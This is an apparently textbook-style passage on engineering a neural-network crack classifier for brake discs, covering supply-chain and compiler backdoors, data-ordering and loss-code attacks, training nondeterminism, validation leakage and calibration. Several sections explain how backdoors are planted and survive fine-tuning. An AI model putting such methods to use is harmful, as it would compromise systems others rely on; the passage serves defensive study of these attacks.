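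Engineers cannot collect counterexamples to a trigger they don't know about. Fine-tuning may still damage a backdoor, because the neurons that detect the trigger also respond to ordinary features, and training on those features changes the neurons' weights.

In *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a backdoored network on aerial photographs in 45 classes. Four older attacks then succeeded 2% to 22% of the time. The paper's own attack succeeded 87% of the time, even though its trigger had almost no effect on the model that the attacker would release, before fine-tuning.

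The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the model on similar data and searches for a trigger that works on all of them but not on the original. The attacker then trains the original to do the victim's task and to respond to the trigger. Finally, the attacker uses more training to suppress that response without erasing everything that produces it, so the victim's fine-tuning can bring the response back. Learning the real task and the backdoor together appears to be essential. Versions of the poisoned model that did the real task better also had backdoors that survived fine-tuning better.

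The attacker must guess the victim's task and the class to attack. When the team prepared a model for photographs of house numbers and then fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the trigger changed only 0.04% of eligible answers, compared with 45% on house numbers. An attacker would therefore need pictures much like the victim's, though not necessarily from the same collection.

Several defences also failed. One removed neurons that clean pictures rarely activated, but the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after fine-tuning. Another cut the attack's success rate to below 4%, but in one case further training on clean data brought it back up to 47%. The exception was CLIP-Inspector, which works only on CLIP models, a family of networks that match pictures with text. It found the backdoor in all five models tested and cut the success rate to about 2%.

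Other kinds of backdoor may also survive a fairly short round of fine-tuning. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), an attack on a CLIP model still succeeded 94% of the time after the model was fine-tuned with three passes through 30,000 clean pictures. Engineers can instead screen pictures as they arrive. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gradually covers more of each picture and tracks the network's internal description of it. If the description jumps from one group to another, the cover may have just hidden a trigger.

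### Files that run code and packages that change hands

Some model files can run an attacker's code when they are opened. Many Python programs store models in a format called pickle, which records instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can include a command to run any program, so an attacker could use a model file to steal the factory's photographs or install other software. A format such as safetensors removes this risk by storing only numbers and their descriptions, but the numbers themselves can still contain a backdoor. Storing the architecture as a graph of permitted operations also keeps out arbitrary code, but Langford and colleagues designed their backdoors to use only operations that such graphs allow.

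Vulnerabilities can also enter through the software around the model. A typical machine-learning program uses many packages, which themselves use other packages. In late 2022, a compromised package got into the nightly test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and many users had to reinstall PyTorch. Langford and colleagues also describe attackers who registered abandoned model names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so that programs requesting the original model by name would download the attacker's file.

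*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, as another case of attackers compromising AI software that others then used. These incidents are better evidence of a present danger than architectural backdoors, which the studies above demonstrated only in laboratories. An attacker who controls a package on the training computer may also have easier options than planting a hidden trigger, such as copying the photographs or replacing the finished model.

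### Compilers that add behaviour

A compiler translates a trained network into instructions for a particular processor. In *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), the researchers altered TVM, a popular compiler for neural networks, so that it added a backdoor to any network it translated, although the training data, architecture and weights were clean.

The trigger was a patch of 10 × 10 pixels in three colours. In each colour, a pixel either matched a base value or differed from it by one brightness level, following a secret pattern. With 300 such choices, there were 2^300 possible patterns, so testing with ordinary pictures would not find the right one. The attack succeeded every time and did not change the answers for clean pictures.

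When the team inspected a compiled language model with the same kind of backdoor, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. They thought an inspector could find these only by knowing what to look for. Adding random noise to each picture would probably disable this version, and camera noise would make such a delicate pattern hard to use on a real disc. But an attacker could design a sturdier trigger.

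A compiler can also introduce a vulnerability even if nobody has tampered with it. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, which can change how numbers are rounded. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models in which a trigger does nothing before compilation but works every time afterwards. The attack succeeded across six models and three unmodified commercial compilers. A factory that checks a model only before compilation could therefore miss the attack.

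Starting again from an earlier stage removes some backdoors but not others:

| Where the backdoor is | After fine-tuning | After training from random weights | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights | Often weaker, but some survive | Gone | The model's response to possible triggers |
| Architecture | Can survive | Can survive | Paths that bypass the trainable layers |
| Altered compiler | Returns if the engineers use it again | Returns if the engineers use it again | The compiler and the program it produces |

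### Qualifying the tools

The functional safety standard IEC 61508 puts tools into three classes according to how a fault in the tool could reach the product. A text editor used for writing requirements is in the lowest class because it contributes nothing to the running program. A test tool is in the middle class because it can miss a fault but not create one. A compiler is in the highest class because its output becomes part of the product. By this logic, the program that calculates the held-out miss rate resembles a test tool, and the training framework resembles a compiler.

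Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it is fit for this role, such as a specification, tests, a record of known faults and limits on how engineers may use it. In 2022, Doran wrote that TensorFlow Lite, a tool for running networks on small devices, was not qualified, and neither was Linux, the operating system its output needed. Doran thought it might be possible to qualify the part of TensorFlow Lite that runs on the device. Keras, another common framework, looked more promising because other software can turn its networks into C code that standard analysis tools can examine, but Keras itself would also need to be qualified.

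Suppliers may have qualified particular products since then. Qualification is mainly a defence against mistakes. It covers a stated version and use, so the factory should ask for evidence about the exact version it plans to install. The factory could also rely less on the tools by checking their output, for example by comparing the compiled classifier with the original on thousands of photographs. This would catch many accidental errors, but not a backdoor like ImpNet, which changes the classifier's output only when its trigger is present.

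### What a signature proves

A supplier can sign a model or package to guard against tampering. The supplier calculates a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key, and the factory verifies the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed this file and that it has not changed since, but not that the file is harmless. Clifford and colleagues point out that the user still has to trust the supplier's whole supply chain. If the supplier unknowingly used an altered compiler or a poisoned data set, the signature on the finished model will still be valid.

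An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package and its version. For a classifier, it should also list the pre-trained model, the source of the architecture, the data sets, the compiler and the scaling method. When a supplier announces that a version was compromised, the factory can quickly check whether it used that version and which classifiers it has to rebuild, although the inventory does not prevent an attack. If the inventory also records a hash for each file, an automatic download will fail when someone takes over an old model name and offers a different file.

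## What can go wrong in the training run itself?

Even if the factory's inventory is complete and every hash matches, engineers who train the same network twice on the same photographs will usually get two different classifiers, because training is partly random. A run can also go wrong because the loss gives a missed crack the same weight as any other error, or because someone tampers with the training process without touching the photographs.

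### Where the randomness comes from

The training program uses random numbers for several jobs. It sets the starting weights at random, because neurons with identical weights would get identical slopes and never learn different features. It picks the held-out photographs at random and shuffles the rest before each pass. The order matters because the program updates the weights after every small batch of photographs. Many programs also flip or crop pictures at random, or use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

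These numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates a long sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same generator produces the same sequence when given the same seed.

Even with a fixed seed, the arithmetic can vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add. With three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

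100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

Real computers keep more digits, but a graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small network 1,000 times from the same starting weights produced 1,000 different sets of final weights.

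Tiny differences grow because each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store. After three passes through the data, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%, though both finished at about 90%.

Researchers trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10, varying one source of randomness at a time. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test pictures, whether the researchers varied the starting weights, the order of the training pictures or only the low-level arithmetic. Controlling some of these sources therefore does little to reduce disagreement if others remain.

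### Two classifiers with the same error rate

Doran trained a network on each of two similar platforms to recognise handwritten digits, with 1,000 passes through the data each time. The software chose the training pictures at random and reshuffled them before every pass. The two networks had similar recognition rates but different false positives. This is a small illustration, with two runs and no error counts, and the final check included pictures from the training set.

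Simple arithmetic shows how far two such classifiers can differ. If each is wrong about 2% of 10,000 discs, each makes 200 errors. With only two classes, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2% + 2% − 2 × (share of discs that both get wrong)

Two disc classifiers from different training runs never disagree if they make the same errors, and disagree on 4% of the discs, or 400 a day, if they share none. Summers and Dinneen's networks were each wrong about 10% of the time and disagreed on about 10.7% of pictures, roughly half of the 20% they would have reached with no shared errors. If the disc classifiers behaved similarly, the verdict on about 200 discs a day would depend on which training run the factory used.

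This complicates accident investigations. If a disc breaks on the road and the engineers retrain the network to find out why it passed that disc, the retrained network may well reject the disc.

### When the held-out data cannot choose between models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave differently on other data, and engineers can't use the held-out results to choose between them.

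This problem differs from that of the blue mat, which predicted every label, so any network trained on those photographs would probably use it. Suppose instead that the photographs are good, and that one network recognises cracks by their darkness and another by their shape. Both have a miss rate of 2%. When the lamp fades and every disc looks darker, the first network may fail while the second works as before. The engineers did not choose between darkness and shape, so which one a network uses depends on the seed.

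To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the ordinary test pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

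The team found a similar problem in a medical system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They fine-tuned ten versions from different random starting weights and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was not used in training. The versions' results varied more on these pictures than on the standard test.

Speech recognition is a more extreme example, although it transcribes words rather than sorting inputs into a few classes. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned one model with six random seeds. The error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on another collection. The seed that did best on the first test did worst on the second. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed but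 did not remove it.

But runs can score differently on a test set without differing much in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart on the test set. Jordan divided the test pictures into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, they beat the average by only 0.02 points. Most of the variation was luck with particular pictures, and the networks were almost equally accurate on new pictures of the same kind.

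Jordan found that this does not hold when the test data differ from the training data, the case that concerns D'Amour and colleagues. Even where it holds, the networks can give different answers. One test picture, for example, was classified correctly in 36% of the runs.

Small test sets make rare classes especially hard to judge. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) trained 20 networks to classify heart rhythms. The networks' AUCs, each averaged over all the rhythms, varied by about 4 percentage points, but for one rare rhythm the AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. Only 14 test recordings showed that rhythm, so some of the range probably comes from the kind of luck that Jordan describes.

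If the disc factory trained 50 networks and installed the one with the lowest held-out miss rate, it would probably gain little on ordinary discs, and the measured miss rate would understate the true one. Comparing several networks on discs photographed with a dim lamp or a dusty lens would be more useful. If their results differ widely, the training data do not determine how the classifier will behave in those conditions.

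### What a missed crack should cost

The choice of loss is also a safety decision, even if nobody makes it deliberately. The usual loss penalises a low score for the recorded class equally, whether that class is "cracked" or "sound". If the factory then rejects discs that score above 0.5 for "cracked", it treats a missed crack and a wrongly rejected disc as equally bad.

Suppose a missed crack actually costs 100 times as much as a false rejection. Let p be the probability that a disc is cracked. Passing it has an expected cost of 100p, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The factory should reject the disc when

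100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101 ≈ 1%

At a threshold of 50%, the classifier would pass a disc that has a 40% chance of being cracked, even though the expected loss is 40 for passing it and 0.6 for rejecting it.

Accuracy, the share of all discs that the classifier labels correctly, ignores these costs. The table compares the classifier from the first example with one that passes every disc:

| Classifier | Cracks missed | Sound discs rejected | Accuracy | Total cost |
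|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 2% of each class | 2 | 198 | 98% | 398 |
| Passes everything | 100 | 0 | 99% | 10,000 |

If the training program keeps whichever version has the highest accuracy, it will choose the one that never finds a crack.

The engineers can lower the threshold to 1% after training, or they can multiply the loss for every cracked disc by 100 during training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the weighted loss leads to a score of

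100p / (100p + 1 − p)

which reaches 0.5 exactly when p is 1/101. The two methods then give the same verdicts. If one engineer weights the loss and another lowers the threshold, though, the classifier will reject discs with a crack probability of only about 1 in 10,000, which could be nearly all of them.

A 1% threshold works only if scores near 1% are accurate probabilities. This is hard to check, because even with accurate scores only about one in a hundred such discs is cracked. The factor of 100 is a judgement about injuries and money, so the people responsible for brake safety should set it. They may want a much higher factor for the shattering crack than for a shallow one, and would then need a classifier that distinguishes the two.

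### Attacks that leave the photographs alone

An attacker can interfere with training without corrupting any data. In 2022, Doran knew of only one kind of attack like this that was specific to machine learning, in which the attacker disturbs the gradients or the loss inside the training tool. Researchers had already demonstrated other kinds by then.

An attacker can change the order of the examples. Training relies on each batch being a random sample, so that the slopes calculated from it are correct on average. If all the cracked discs come first and thousands of sound ones follow, the later updates can undo much of what the classifier learnt about cracks. This can also happen by accident if the files are sorted by label and somebody turns shuffling off.

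*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed how an attacker who controls the loading or storage software could do this deliberately. Changing only the order of the batches reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 91% to between 78% and 80%, but had little effect on a classifier of news articles. Regrouping the pictures within batches did far more damage. Another version of the attack planted a backdoor by choosing and repeating genuine pictures. The backdoor worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model, and 68% if not, compared with 99% for a backdoor planted using poisoned pictures. The factory would probably notice a large drop in accuracy, but could easily miss a backdoor.

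A second attack alters the code that calculates the loss. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes altered code that creates examples with a trigger during training and adds them to the calculation. The attacker never needs to see the factory's photographs or the finished network. Hashes of the stored photographs would still match, because the extra examples exist only in the computer's memory.

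At the time, tests in three popular code collections checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained), not its value. The disc factory could add a test to check that a cracked disc scoring 0.27 for "cracked" has a loss of 1.31. This would catch many ordinary mistakes, but the malicious code can stay inactive until the network is nearly trained, so a short test might not detect it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore recommend carefully reviewing every change to the code.

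The random-number source is a third target. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, describe how an attacker who controls it could influence the starting weights, the order of examples or the division between training and held-out data. They found machine-learning software that took its seed from the system time or a fixed piece of text, which can make the numbers predictable. They propose a defence that finds insecure random functions in a library and replaces them while the program runs. It slows the program moderately, or considerably if it also tests the quality of the numbers.

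*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes an attack in which a server training a network for a customer manipulates which neurons dropout switches off. The customer would struggle to prove this afterwards, because recording every choice takes a lot of resources. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) demonstrates that an altered random number generator can also falsify a safety certificate stating how much change to an input a classifier can tolerate.

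All of these are laboratory demonstrations. An attacker also needs access to the training computer or its software.

### Making a run repeatable

Fixing the random seed is the easiest precaution. It reproduces the starting weights, the data split and the shuffling, as long as the engineers also keep the same software and set the seed for every random number generator. To control rounding too, they need deterministic kernels, which are small programs on the graphics processor that always add numbers in the same order.

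Even this usually guarantees identical results only on the same kind of machine. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different graphics processors split up the same sums differently, so an auditor who repeats a run on a different type of processor may end up with quite different weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls repetition on one machine "determinism" and exact repetition across different hardware "reproducibility".

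The company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that every operation gives the same result on several types of processor. It published the data and code, saved the model every 100 steps and recorded a hash at every step. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the hashes. Many auditors could together check the whole run.

The overhead of repeatability varies greatly. Two other studies of language models are useful for comparison. *DASH* (2026) tries to speed up one deterministic operation, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a developer's description of its own model.

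| Source | What repeats exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Low-level operations in an image network | About 15% slower |
| *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity* | Ten passes of a very small network | 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18 |
| *DASH* | An operation called attention | Up to 37.9% slower before the improvements |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The developer's whole training process | "Minimal", by its own account |
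| Donaghy and colleagues | Every operation, across different hardware | About 5 times the cost of optimised software |

A disc classifier is small, so it would probably be practical for the factory to train it deterministically on one type of machine, even if this took twice as long. Making the training exactly repeatable across different hardware is harder to justify unless an outside auditor needs it.

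The factory should also keep a signed training record. The record would list the hashes of the photographs and code, the software versions, the settings, the seeds, the exact split, and a hash of the weights after each pass. After an accident, the engineers could confirm which run produced the installed classifier and repeat that run to look for the cause.

A classifier can still be wrong even if the training software's output is deterministic and traceable, as Doran wants. If the engineers repeat the run with the March inspector's labels, they will get the same classifier, and it will pass the same hairline cracks. Donaghy and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their audit does not remove biases from a model.

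Reproducing a training run exactly does not rule out an attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that an attacker who manipulates the randomness can plant a backdoor even if an auditor verifies that the training followed the prescribed procedure. The auditor should therefore check where the random numbers came from, and the developer should not let one person try several seeds and then choose one.

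A fixed seed can also hide underspecification, because engineers who always use the same seed see only one of the possible classifiers. If they train with several seeds and record each run, they can see how much the results vary and still reproduce whichever classifier they install.

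## What can validation show, and what can it miss?

Whichever training run the factory chooses, the engineers will judge the classifier by its errors on photographs they kept out of training. If it passes 3 of 150 held-out cracked discs, its measured miss rate is 2%. This is an unbiased estimate of the true miss rate if the labels are correct and the test examples meet two conditions. They must be independent random draws from the same source as the examples in use, and they must play no part in training or in choosing the model. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) set out both conditions for programs that detect faulty bearings.

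Even then, 150 discs give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. With 3 misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. In the factory, that could mean anything from one missed disc every two or three days to nearly six a day.

### Three thousand cracked discs without a miss

Suppose the brake engineers want a miss rate below 0.1%. If the true rate is m, the probability that the classifier catches n cracked discs in a row is (1 − m)^n. The engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below m if this probability is at most 5%:

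(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3/m

For m = 0.1%, they need to test the classifier on about 3,000 cracked discs without a miss. If 1% of discs are cracked, they must test 300,000 discs, or 30 days of production, and use ultrasound or a similar test to find all the cracked ones.

A good classifier can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cracked discs without a miss. The engineers could allow one miss, but would then need about 4,700 cracked discs.

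Safety standards require much lower failure rates. For safety functions in frequent use, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures to fewer than one in 100,000 hours at its lowest level and one in 100 million hours at its highest. The table assumes that every missed crack is a dangerous failure and that the line runs day and night.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cracked discs tested without a miss | Time needed |
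|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 2% | 149 | 1.5 days |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | About 3,000 | 30 days |
| Miss rate below 0.01% | About 30,000 | 300 days |
| Less than one miss in 100,000 hours | 1.25 million | 34 years |
| Less than one miss in 100 million hours | 1.25 billion | 34,000 years |

Running the same classifier on many lines would shorten these times, but retraining it would restart the count. A claim at the level of IEC 61508 must therefore rest partly on something besides tests of the classifier, such as a second inspection after the camera.

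### Ten photographs of the same disc

The engineers might try to save time by photographing 300 cracked discs ten times each. The 3,000 photographs would not be independent tests, because a classifier that misses a crack in one photograph will probably miss it in the others.

Repeated photographs do more harm if the engineers split the collection at random. With 70% of the photographs in training, the chance that a held-out photograph has none of the nine other photographs of the same disc in the training set is 0.3^9, or about 1 in 50,000. The classifier can then recognise the disc by a scratch and reproduce its label without detecting a crack. This is called leakage. Information that would not be available in use reaches training and makes the test results too good.

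Vieira and colleagues measured the effect with vibration recordings of 17 bearings from Paderborn University. Earlier researchers had found lower scores on new bearings, but they had also trained on fewer bearings, which could explain part of the drop. Vieira and colleagues kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings. They repeated this for three forms of input: the raw signal, its frequencies, and its envelope spectrum, which describes how the strength of the vibration rises and falls.

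| Test recordings | AUC, raw signal | AUC, frequencies | AUC, envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Same bearings, new operating condition | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Same bearings and conditions, new recording | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Networks that took frequencies as input looked perfect on familiar bearings but did little better than guessing on new ones. The leaky test also hid the advantage of the envelope spectrum, so engineers who relied on that test could easily have chosen the wrong input. Results for new bearings varied widely between splits, as expected with so few bearings.

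Leakage can raise a test score above the best accuracy possible on new data. In a simulation by the same team, that limit was 90.3% for new bearings, but a simple classifier exceeded it when the test included bearings from training.

The factory should put all the photographs of a disc on the same side of the split. If discs from one batch of iron look alike and the classifier will meet new batches, the factory should keep each batch together too. Hospitals have the same problem with multiple images of one patient. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, reports that published classifiers usually exceed 95% accuracy when researchers pick test images at random, but reach only 60% to 90% when the test patients are new.

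### How common is leakage?

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage. The examples below are from the disc factory.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The engineers report the miss rate on the training photographs |
| Preparing training and test data together | They duplicate the rare cracked examples first and split the collection afterwards |
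| Selecting features on all the data | They use every label to decide which part of the picture to keep |
| Duplicates | The same photograph is in the store under two names |
| A feature that would not be available in use | The classifier sees which discs an inspector sent for ultrasound |
| Test data from before the training data | They train on June's discs and test on May's |
| Related examples on both sides | Photographs of one disc are in both sets |
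| An unrepresentative test set | They leave out discs with doubtful cracks |

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields. Together, the reviews had found errors in 294 papers, with leakage in every field. In some cases, correcting the errors overturned the main finding. For example, several papers had claimed that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a far older and simpler method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leakage.

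The count has since more than doubled. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by the same researchers, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. They write in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that they suspect this is still a vast underestimate. The totals don't show what share of all papers has leakage, because the reviews are not a random sample and most checked only each paper's text, not its code.

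Smaller surveys report proportions for particular fields. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. None reported using different bearings for training and testing, and all claimed results above 94%.

Arp and colleagues looked for ten pitfalls in 30 computer security papers and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% had some form of what they call data snooping, which covers most of the leakage in the table above. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in them. These judgements are open to some dispute, because researchers who replied to a survey about their own papers agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average.

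### Using one test set many times

Leakage can also occur through the engineers' own decisions. Suppose they train 50 networks with different seeds, and every one has a true miss rate of 2%. On 150 cracked discs, each network has a probability of 0.98^150, or about 5%, of missing none. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one of the 50 misses none is

1 − (1 − 0.048)^50 ≈ 0.92

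The engineers would probably install that network and claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 2%, although it is no better than the other 49. Real networks share many errors, so the probability is lower than 92%, but the claim would still be unjustified. Setting the rejection threshold on the test data has a similar effect, and Arp and colleagues list it as a separate pitfall.

The usual remedy is to divide the data into three sets. The engineers train on the first, use the second to choose the design, the seed and the threshold, and test the chosen classifier once on the third. If it fails and they study the missed discs to improve the next version, they need new discs for the next test.

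The engineers can also plan for several attempts. To allow five, they could demand 99% confidence each time instead of 95%, which raises the number of cracked discs required from 3,000 to about 4,600. This keeps the overall risk of a false claim at 5%, but only if they learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed.

Nobody can enforce such a limit on a public test set. Arp and colleagues point out that researchers who develop methods on well-known data sets implicitly use knowledge of the test data, and they recommend also testing on more recent data.

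### Averages that hide a failing group

A large change in the errors that matter may barely affect a single score. Arp and colleagues trained and tested DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. When they replaced the malicious apps with malicious ones from Google's store, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the miss rate rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. The detector trained on the first collection had partly learnt to tell the stores apart.

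AUC can mislead because it measures how well a classifier ranks examples, not where it sets the threshold between classes. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* found that GPT-5.4 had the best AUC of the models compared but would be a poor detector on its own because it missed so many positive cases.

The miss rate is also an average over every kind of crack, so it can hide failures on one kind. Medical researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*: one label covers several groups of patients, and a classifier fails on one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups.

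The best-known example is the collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a tube called a chest drain. Zech and colleagues feared that a classifier might learn to look for the drain. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* notes a concern that X-rays with chest tubes in ChestX-ray14, a public collection from NIH, were frequently labelled as showing a collapsed lung. Suppose a test includes 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 800 with a drain and 200 without. A classifier that misses 2% of the first group and 40% of the second misses 96 patients, or 9.6% overall. That rate may look acceptable even though 80 of the missed patients have had no treatment and are the ones who most need the diagnosis.

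The 2019 study describes three ways to look for such groups. In the factory, the engineers could give each type of crack its own label and calculate a miss rate for each. They could have a brake expert look through the misses for a pattern. Or they could use an algorithm to group discs that the network treats as similar, and check whether any group has an unusually high error rate.

Developers can compare miss rates between groups only if someone has recorded the feature that distinguishes them, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures don't always follow the information developers have. Using an algorithm to group the pictures doesn't require such records, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how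 a scanner produced the picture. The network's internal signals may therefore not separate the pictures by the difference that causes the errors.

Small groups are also hard to test, even when everyone knows about them. One cracked disc in 500 has the shattering crack, so a test with 3,000 cracked discs contains about six examples. If the classifier catches all six, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 39% of such cracks. To show a miss rate below 0.1% for this type, they would need 3,000 examples, which the line would take 41 years to produce. They would have to make the cracks deliberately, and the result would then apply to artificial cracks.

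Random stress tests can also miss weak groups. Zhu and colleagues built a program that searches for the pattern of data errors that does the most damage to a whole machine-learning process, including its data cleaning. Corrupting about 5% of the data in such a pattern did far more harm than random errors. Engineers who test their process by deleting or flipping records at random could therefore overestimate how well it tolerates bad data.

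### Why 99% confidence need not mean 1% error

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies. Among all the discs that get a score of s for "cracked", a share s should be cracked:

P(cracked | score for "cracked" = s) = s

To check calibration, the engineers group held-out discs by score. Suppose 2,000 discs have a score of about 0.99 for "sound". If the classifier is calibrated, about 20 are cracked. If ultrasound finds 60 cracked discs, the error rate at a stated confidence of 99% is 3%.

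Training can produce this overconfidence. If the network's last layer outputs 1 for "cracked" and 2 for "sound" for a disc, the score for "sound" is 0.73. Tripling both numbers raises the score to 0.95. The verdict is the same and the network has learnt nothing new about cracks, but if the label is "sound", the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05. Once a network classifies all its training photographs correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by inflating its scores. On new discs, where it does make mistakes, the inflated scores are too high.

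Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the last layer's numbers by a constant T before softmax. The engineers choose T on held-out data. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of ln 99, or about 4.6, between the two numbers. Dividing by T = 1.32 reduces the difference to 3.5 and the score to 0.97, which matches the 3% error rate. A single constant cannot correct every kind of miscalibration, and it does not change which class has the higher score.

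A calibrated classifier may still be useless. On a production line where 99% of discs are sound, a program that gives every disc a score of 0.99 for "sound" is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a cracked disc.

Calibration is also an average. Suppose 2,000 discs have a score of 0.99 and 20 of them are cracked, which matches the 1% that the score implies. If all 20 are among the 100 discs with a faint dark line, a disc with that line has a 20% chance of being cracked.

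### A test without the trigger

Larger test sets make all these estimates more precise, but even 300,000 ordinary discs won't reveal a backdoor if none of them has the trigger. If the engineers suspected that yellow paint was the trigger, they could add yellow dots to some test discs, but they can't try every possible mark.

Searching for the trigger or examining the weights sometimes reveals a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that in some cases no practical search can succeed. In its definition, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

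There are two main theorems, with different assumptions:

| | Assumption | Which classifiers | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theorem | One-way functions exist | Any | Submit inputs and read the answers |
| Second theorem | Certain lattice problems are hard | Those trained with random Fourier features | Read all the weights and the training data |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on such functions, though nobody has proved that they exist. They make digital signatures possible, and the first theorem uses a signature as the trigger. The backdoored classifier treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature, so they cannot feasibly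 find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. However, the proof does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the network's code or weights.

The second theorem covers inspectors who can read everything, but only for a simple kind of network. Its answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

where x is the input, training sets only the weights w, and the vectors g and the constants b are random. The attacker chooses vectors g that look random but have a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to x then shifts each cosine by roughly half a cycle, and since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and so does the answer. Finding the regularity would require solving lattice problems, which ask for short vectors in high-dimensional grids and which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum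 computers.

Anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can calculate this backdoor's key and use it on other inputs. The proof does not cover ordinary deep networks, in which training changes all the weights. The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons, but calls its results a proof of concept and leaves open whether such backdoors survive further training. The theorems rule out a general method that detects every backdoor, but they don't show that a backdoor in the disc factory's classifier would be undetectable.

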